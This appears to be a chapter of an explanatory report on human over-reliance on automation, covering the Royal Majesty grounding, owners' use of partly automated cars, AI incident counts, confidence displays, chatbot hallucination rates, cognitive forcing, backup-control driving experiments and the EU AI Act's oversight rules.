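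## Does the same thing happen outside the laboratory?

Accidents, surveys and recordings of everyday driving show that people also over-rely on machines outside the laboratory, although this evidence seldom shows how much difference a warning made. In most of the experiments, researchers chose the hazard and kept participants from harm, and few participants had used the machine for more than a few hours. Ship's officers and car owners may have used theirs for years, and they have much more to lose.

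### How the *Royal Majesty* ran aground

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next day, with 1,509 people on board, it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

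An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate did not allow for the wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west. On the bridge display, the ship still appeared to be on its route. Lee and See wrote that it drifted for 24 hours, but by the NTSB's times it drifted for more than 33.

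The receiver did warn that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR". The letters were small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. All the officers who stood watch knew what the letters meant and had seen them on earlier voyages. They plotted the ship's position from the same receiver every hour, yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters on this voyage.

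This case-specific warning was correct, but the officers had learned to depend on a different alarm. The GPS signal had often become unreliable for a few minutes at a time, making the map on the display jump about, and this usually set off a loud alarm on the autopilot. The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. On this voyage, the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass readings, so the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The officers expected a GPS fault to set off the alarm because they had not experienced a fault like this one.

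Plotting the position by hand did not protect the ship, because the figures came from the faulty receiver. The ship also had Loran-C, a separate navigation system based on land radio stations. Near the US coast, the two systems normally agreed to within about 500 metres. When the ship ran aground, they were at least 15 miles apart, more than 50 times the usual difference. The chief officer testified to comparing them that afternoon and finding them only about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. The second officer treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, so it could help only if someone noticed the failure.

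### The last four hours

As the ship approached land, its officers expected to pass a line of buoys marking the shipping lane to Boston. Several things they saw or heard about did not fit the display:

| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appeared where the first buoy should be, but glare hid it from view | The chief officer took it for the buoy |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
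| About 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the captain it had |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |

The radar target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck and was about 15 miles from the buoy the chief officer expected. By coincidence, it appeared at about the right time and place, so it seemed to confirm the display.

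The red lights should have raised more doubt, because ships in the shipping lane could not normally see them. They were on Nantucket's radio towers, about 30 miles away. The second officer had heard the lookouts' reports. When asked about the false report of the second buoy, the officer testified to having "checked the GPS" and being "on track", and suggested that the radar might have missed the buoy. If the officer realized that the lights and the missing buoy contradicted the display, this was strong automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense; otherwise, the officer noticed the signs but failed to understand them.

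The officers also missed two simple chances to discover the error. The radar in use was set to a range of 6 miles, and a 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. At its usual 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The manual from the autopilot's maker, STN Atlas, also gave a general warning that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. The captain reported reading all the manuals, and the second officer's training had included reading them. The NTSB suggested that, because GPS had been reliable for years, the officers may have come to believe they no longer needed two independent sources for the ship's position. This is an inference from their behaviour and testimony, but it fits the experiments in which people gave more weight to a good record than to a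 stated warning.

### What owners of partly automated cars say

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan and Infiniti ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. A summary of the survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, describes this as letting the car drive without having to watch the road. Doing so is unsafe with all three systems.

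Users of all three systems also said they were more likely to actually do things like eat or text when the system was on. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and refused to restart. Both systems do this to drivers who keep ignoring reminders to pay attention, though some users had confused this shutoff with a temporary interruption.

Drivers of all three cars had to watch the road, so the large differences between the groups of drivers suggest that more than the warning mattered. IIHS thought design and marketing had probably contributed. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The name "Autopilot" suggests an aircraft system, while "ProPILOT Assist" suggests help for a driver. But the owners also differed. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were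 men, while ProPILOT owners were more evenly split. People who want a car that drives itself may also choose one that seems to do so.

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites a study by Teoh that compared the names of five Level 2 driving automation systems. People were most likely to think it safe to do things such as taking their hands off the wheel when the system was called "Autopilot".

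### The same drivers with a reliable system and an unreliable one

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users in 2022. Of these, 82% had both Autopilot, which was meant for highways, and FSD Beta, an unfinished system that also drove on city streets. Before people could use FSD Beta, Tesla emailed them a warning that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them not to become complacent. In the same email, Tesla said that drivers must stay alert when using Autopilot.

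The interviewees treated the two systems differently. Forty-six said they had become complacent with Autopilot and taken their eyes off the road. One had gone 44 miles on a freeway without looking up. Another was busy talking when the car ran over a block of Styrofoam that it had not detected, much like the bag on the Volvo test track. People said they had to watch FSD Beta constantly, and one had taken over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) uses the same interviews and reports that 93% said they trusted Autopilot and 42% said they trusted FSD Beta.

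This suggests that seeing a system fail keeps drivers more alert than reading that it can. But Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that the email, which was mainly about FSD Beta, had itself made people more aware of the need to watch that system. One person said, "By definition, I'm not allowed to trust it." FSD Beta also drove on more difficult roads, and people had used it for only about 8 months on average, compared with 27 for Autopilot. Either difference could also have made them more careful.

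Most interviewees knew the rules for Autopilot. When asked whether it made driving autonomous, 79% said no, and 90% agreed that it was a hands-on feature. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker concluded that understanding the system correctly did not stop people from misusing it. Some had hung weights on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that detects hands. Others thought Autopilot made them safer when they were tired, distracted or had been drinking. Reminding drivers to pay attention may do little for people like these, who understand the instruction but believe that ignoring it is safe or even makes them safer.

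The interviewees came mainly from online Tesla groups, 91% were men, and 30% were engineers, so they don't represent drivers in general. The 46 also include only people who brought up complacency in a long conversation, and others may have been complacent without mentioning it.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) recorded what drivers did instead of asking them. The researchers lent Teslas to 14 people who had never used partial automation, trained them for about an hour and a half and filmed them for a month. When the car detected no turning force on the wheel, it displayed a reminder. If the driver did not respond, it added sounds, then slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The recordings contained 3,858 reminders over 1,233 trips.

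As the month went on, the drivers responded to reminders faster and had fewer lockouts (16 in all). But they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and they set off more first reminders. Mueller and colleagues concluded that the drivers had learned how long they could look away before the alerts escalated. The study had no group without reminders, so the drivers might have looked away even more without them.

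### Counting over-reliance in a database of AI incidents

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) tried to count cases of over-reliance across all kinds of AI. They used three language models to classify 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Working from each incident's title and description, the models judged whether people had relied on AI without adequately checking or supervising it. All three models classified 147 incidents (11%) as over-reliance, and only these were counted. The yearly number of such incidents rose as AI use spread, and they remained a sustained share of all incidents over the decade.

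To test the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers. The researcher and the models agreed on 78. Corrected for chance, their agreement was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models may have missed many cases. The published figures imply that the researcher agreed with the models on 26 of the 37 incidents they had labelled as over-reliance, and found another 11 among the 63 they had not. If those rates held for the whole database, about 310 incidents would qualify, more than twice the published count. That estimate is rough, partly because Ibrahim and colleagues describe choosing 50 incidents with the label and 50 without, but their results give 37 and 63. They recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

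Even if every label were correct, the database would not show how often people over-rely on AI, because it does not count the times people used AI without incident. It also depends on which harms people report. A case can count as over-reliance even if nobody warned the user, so the 147 cases include people who ignored a warning and people who never received one.

### What accident records leave out

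One objection to the experiments is that participants may have doubted the danger was real. This objection doesn't apply to accidents such as the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. The ship's officers were trained professionals with no researchers to protect them, yet they relied on a faulty system for more than a day.

But an accident record has no comparison group. To find out whether the letters on the receiver's screen were useless, investigators would need to know how often officers on other voyages saw them and switched to another system. Nobody investigated those voyages, since the ships reached port.

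Drivers' successful interventions go unrecorded for the same reason. According to Nordhoff, Tesla users often took over before the car had done anything dangerous, because they expected it to fail. Suppose a car system fails 10,000 times, and drivers who have read a warning step in all but 10 times. If those 10 failures end in crashes, every crash report will describe a driver who had read the warning and did not act. A reader of the reports might wrongly conclude that the warning never works, although drivers acted correctly 99.9% of the time. Some of those drivers would have stepped in without the warning, so it can't be credited with all the successes.

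Hindsight also makes signs look clearer than they were. At 20:42, nearly two hours before the grounding, a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position close to the *Royal Majesty*'s. The fishermen later said they had meant to tell it that large cruise ships did not usually go there. To someone who knows what happened next, the call sounds like a plain warning. The NTSB still found it reasonable that the second officer had not answered. The position was about 17 miles from where the officer thought the ship was, the calls in English did not sound urgent, and the fishermen spoke Portuguese to each other between them. The NTSB did blame the officer for ignoring the red lights, but it also knew where the ship was when it made that judgement.

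### When blaming the user lets the maker off

The NTSB named over-reliance as only one part of the probable cause. The others were the cruise line's failure to train its officers properly, faults in the design and installation of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. STN Atlas offered classroom and simulator training, but the cruise line had not bought it. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on board, mostly while it was working normally.

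The equipment had faults that the officers could not have found by watching the main console more closely. The receiver marked its positions as invalid when it lost the satellites, but STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, because the company expected a failed receiver to send blank positions instead. The installer had also left the receiver's connection for a loud external alarm unused. With that alarm connected, the officers could have trusted the GPS just as much and still reached Boston safely. The NTSB concluded that it would have alerted them shortly after they left Bermuda.

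The passage in the STN Atlas manual counts against the maker as well as the officers. A company that expects navigators to lose interest in a reliable system has reason to make sure that the system's safety does not depend on their interest. The manual proposed automating the supervision of navigation as a next stage of development. The second officer is still at fault for telling the captain about a buoy that the officer had not seen, since no fault in the equipment required that.

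*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people tend to hold drivers disproportionately responsible for crashes, even when the system's limits left them little chance to respond. Some Tesla users had received little training from the dealership, and some said the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled them at first. A carmaker can advertise hands-free driving, then cite the manual when a driver stops watching the road. The paper notes that Tesla's safety documents assign oversight to the driver, who may then be liable for failing to step in. A warning can therefore affect who is held liable for a crash even if it doesn't help prevent the crash.

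## What makes people heed a warning?

A warning can do more than settle liability if it helps people tell which outputs to doubt. In the periscope experiment by Carter and colleagues, a voice that rose only on wrong advice more than doubled people's score for telling good advice from bad. That signal was never wrong, but real systems can only estimate how likely each output is to be right, and showing people such estimates has worked much less well.

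### Does the signal separate right answers from wrong ones?

In an experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The adviser was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident, and the two labels were equally common.

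The students used the labels. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and they took longer to decide. Overall, they were no more accurate than students who saw no labels.

The adviser's lower confidence was a poor reason to reject its advice. With two options, someone who rejects advice that is 60% likely to be right will be right only 40% of the time. A student who followed all the advice would have been right on 75% of missions. One who rejected it whenever the adviser was somewhat confident would have been right on 65%, the average of 90% on the missions where they followed the advice and 40% on those where they rejected it. The label could help only students who used it to decide which recommendations to check, and whose checks were good enough to improve on the advice.

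The paper contrasts this result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on how pilots respond to ice on their aircraft. The system advising them was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Suppose there were two options and both confidence levels were equally common. Pilots who followed all the advice would be right 57% of the time, and those who rejected only the low-confidence advice would be right 82% of the time. Some pilots did reject all the low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

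People also respond to confidence scores that are unrelated to accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty scores. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers to quiz-style questions.

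With enough practice, people can learn how an AI's confidence scores relate to its accuracy. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's response was correct, using only its reported confidence. They improved when the AI was over-confident, when it was under-confident, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. A score that misleads people at first can therefore become useful, provided it differs between right and wrong answers. But the participants' only task was to judge the score. A bookkeeper who rarely opens an invoice to check the assistant's work would have little chance to learn what its scores mean.

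### How often do chatbots admit that they don't know?

A chatbot can also give a case-specific warning by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models do this. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

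Hallucination rates differ greatly among leading models. The lowest was 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model, answering 79% of all questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% partly or wholly unanswered. That implies a hallucination rate of about 57%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

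These differences affect how much a user should trust an answer. Suppose two chatbots each know the answers to 80 out of 100 questions. One guesses on 4% of the other 20, and the other guesses on 92% of them. The first gives about one wrong answer, so each of its answers has about a 1% chance of being wrong. The second gives about 18 wrong answers, so the chance is about 19%. The first chatbot leaves 19 questions unanswered, but its user knows which ones to look up. A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that refused every question would score 0%.

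Developers have published rules for how their models should express doubt. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should acknowledge uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Under both documents, the doubt a model expresses should vary with the answer, which a permanent disclaimer cannot do. But OpenAI published its ranking well before it released the model that guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer, so a written rule doesn't guarantee how a model will behave.

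### Making people think before they accept

A designer can also leave the advice as it is and change how people use it. Cognitive forcing adds a step, such as a checklist or an enforced pause, that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

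Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace:

| | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
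| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

With cognitive forcing, people followed the AI's wrong suggestions a quarter less often, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. If that drop was real, and mistakes matter equally whether the AI is right or wrong, forcing helps overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Even with forcing, they did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who worked without AI.

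Some of the people who saw the suggestion immediately also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure. They did no better than those who saw only the explanation. No forcing design was significantly better than the others, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a quicker method.

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, these people chose the best replacement for the right ingredient 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For people who enjoy mental effort less, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But forcing made both groups much better at picking which ingredient to replace, so the worry applies mainly to the harder part of the task, choosing the replacement.

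Deciding first may protect people only if they are confident in their own answer. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each one-point rise in people's initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI recommendation that contradicted them. Confident people may therefore reject correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Explanations of the AI's recommendations then made people more confident but not more accurate.

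Another proposal is to replace the AI's verdict with evidence for and against each possible answer, so that people have to reach their own conclusion. Warren and colleagues tested a milder version that kept the verdict and showed two documents of evidence beside it. They found that 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier experiment, people clicked on links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. Participants may have checked the evidence more often because it was on the same screen, but they also knew that their task was to judge the AI.

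Participants used 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 73% of its right ones, setting aside the other 27% of right verdicts for more research. That research would take time in real work, but in the experiment participants only had to select the option. Everyone could open the documents, so the study can't show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), so those who most need to check the AI's verdicts may be the least likely to do so.

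Having doubts is not enough if people try to resolve them by asking the same system. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. The researchers had planted false information in the chatbot's replies. Some of those who used the most false information had hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but then accepted its answers. People who used less of it tended to read the task carefully first and work more independently after checking a reply. An independent check, such as the verification button in Liao and Sundar's health experiment, gives doubtful users somewhere else to look.

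Liu and colleagues suggest that software could detect such habits and interrupt people only when they seem to be over-relying. That would spare careful users the delay that cognitive forcing imposes on everyone. But the habits were only associated with over-reliance, and they did not test whether interrupting people would help.

### Keeping the person in charge

Some designs reduce the need for supervision. A car can issue a take-over request to the driver when it detects that it has reached a limit. Alternatively, the person can drive and the machine can take over only when the person is distracted. A driver who is already steering doesn't have to notice that the machine has failed before starting to act.

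*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) compared these roles in a desktop simulator at Delft University of Technology. The 91 student participants drove for less than three minutes while repeating numbers shown on a laptop beside them. A fallen tree blocked the road after about one minute, and a stalled motorcycle after about two. The researchers had programmed the automation to drive into both without warning.

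Two groups supervised an automated car, one with a hand on the wheel and one without. Four groups drove with a backup that tracked their eyes. For two of these groups, the backup took control whenever the driver looked away for too long. For the other two, it took control only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. A seventh group drove without automation.

| Driver's role | Encounters with an obstacle | Driver did not try to avoid it | Collisions |
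|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off the wheel | 26 | 12 | Not reported |
| Supervising, hand on the wheel | 26 | 4 | Not reported |
| Driving, backup responds to eyes only | 52 | 0 | 12 |
| Driving, backup responds to eyes and danger | 50 | 3 | 33 |
| Driving without automation | 24 | Not reported | 0 |

Supervising drivers failed to respond in 31% of encounters, compared with 3% for drivers with a backup. However, the researchers measured responses differently for the two groups. They checked the data for steering or braking by supervising drivers, while an experimenter judged whether drivers with a backup were trying to avoid the obstacle. In another five collisions, the experimenter did not observe whether the driver was aware of the obstacle. If none of those drivers were aware of it, the backup figure would be 8%, still far below 31%.

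Reversing the roles also kept people's attention on the road. The eye tracker classed drivers with a backup as distracted 54% of the time, about the same as drivers without automation (53%) and much less than drivers who supervised the automation (75%). But drivers with a backup hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while those without automation never did. In 19 of those collisions, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the car. Cabrall and colleagues attribute another 18 to faults in how the system switched control.

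The experiment therefore supports keeping the person in charge, but not this way of doing it. The backup that waited for danger controlled the car only 17% of the time, compared with 56% for the version that responded to eyes alone, and drivers were more satisfied with it, at least when the car displayed its status. But it was involved in nearly three times as many collisions. The version that responded to eyes alone slowed the car whenever the driver looked away, which may have left more time to avoid obstacles. It also cut the distance people covered by about a fifth. A backup that drivers could always overrule by steering might avoid many of these collisions, but the experiment did not test one.

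Holding the wheel seemed to help supervising drivers. At the first obstacle, 10 of the 13 Delft drivers with their hands off the wheel did nothing, compared with 2 of the 13 who had a hand on it. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 200. On the Volvo test track, holding the wheel made no visible difference, but nearly all of those drivers were already looking at the object. The Delft drivers were looking away most of the time, so holding the wheel may have reminded them that they were responsible for steering.

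### Letting people experience a failure first

The Delft drivers with their hands off the wheel also learned quickly from the fallen tree, and only 2 of the 13 failed to respond to the motorcycle a minute later. Experiencing one failure seems to have made them watch for errors when being told to had not. But Cabrall and colleagues caution that real hazards are much rarer, so drivers would have time to relax again.

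In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully after seeing it fail during training. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers told everyone that the aid could be wrong, but only half of the participants saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked more of the information they needed to confirm its diagnoses, although they still did not check everything. The training took extra time, as did the additional checks on every later diagnosis.

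Experiencing a failure may work better than hearing about one because it counts as evidence from the person's own use. In the earlier calculation, a user who treated a warning of 1 failure in 20 as equal to 20 uses could stop checking after about 98 clean uses. If training adds 20 uses with two failures, the user's record becomes three failures in 40 uses, and it takes about 313 clean uses to reach the same point. The user keeps checking more than three times as long, but much of that checking is wasted if the system is very reliable.

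Failures during training can also show people what an error looks like and let them practise finding it. Experience of failure does not always help, perhaps because the failure people saw was unlike the one they later faced. The evacuees at Georgia Tech had watched a robot circle the wrong room, but this taught them little about how to judge its directions in a fire. Training should therefore include the failures that matter most, even if they are rare. A driver who has practised correcting a car that drifts out of its lane still has no experience of one that fails to detect a stationary object.

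### What does European law require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

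These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products, Leaseurope, a leasing-industry association, gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

One objection to the provision on automation bias is that being aware of a tendency does little to stop it. In Skitka's second study, explaining over-reliance to students only modestly reduced how often they followed wrong instructions. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls during a 2016 test of Autopilot. In an email about the test, he acknowledged that this was not a recommended use.

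Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023 shows how little a company might do to inform users. The software update added more prominent alerts, further checks and suspensions for inattentive drivers, but drivers received no training and could skip the written summary. Kahn and colleagues recommend setting standards for what users must understand before they operate such systems. Such standards would be stricter than a notice, but they may not prevent misuse, since many of the Tesla owners who misused Autopilot had understood the rules.

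The objection is weaker against the rest of Article 14, which also covers what overseers can do. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider could try to meet the provision on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual, or with training in which the system visibly fails. Regulators could tell the two apart by planting errors in a system's output, as Beck and colleagues did with emissions figures, and counting how many the overseers find.
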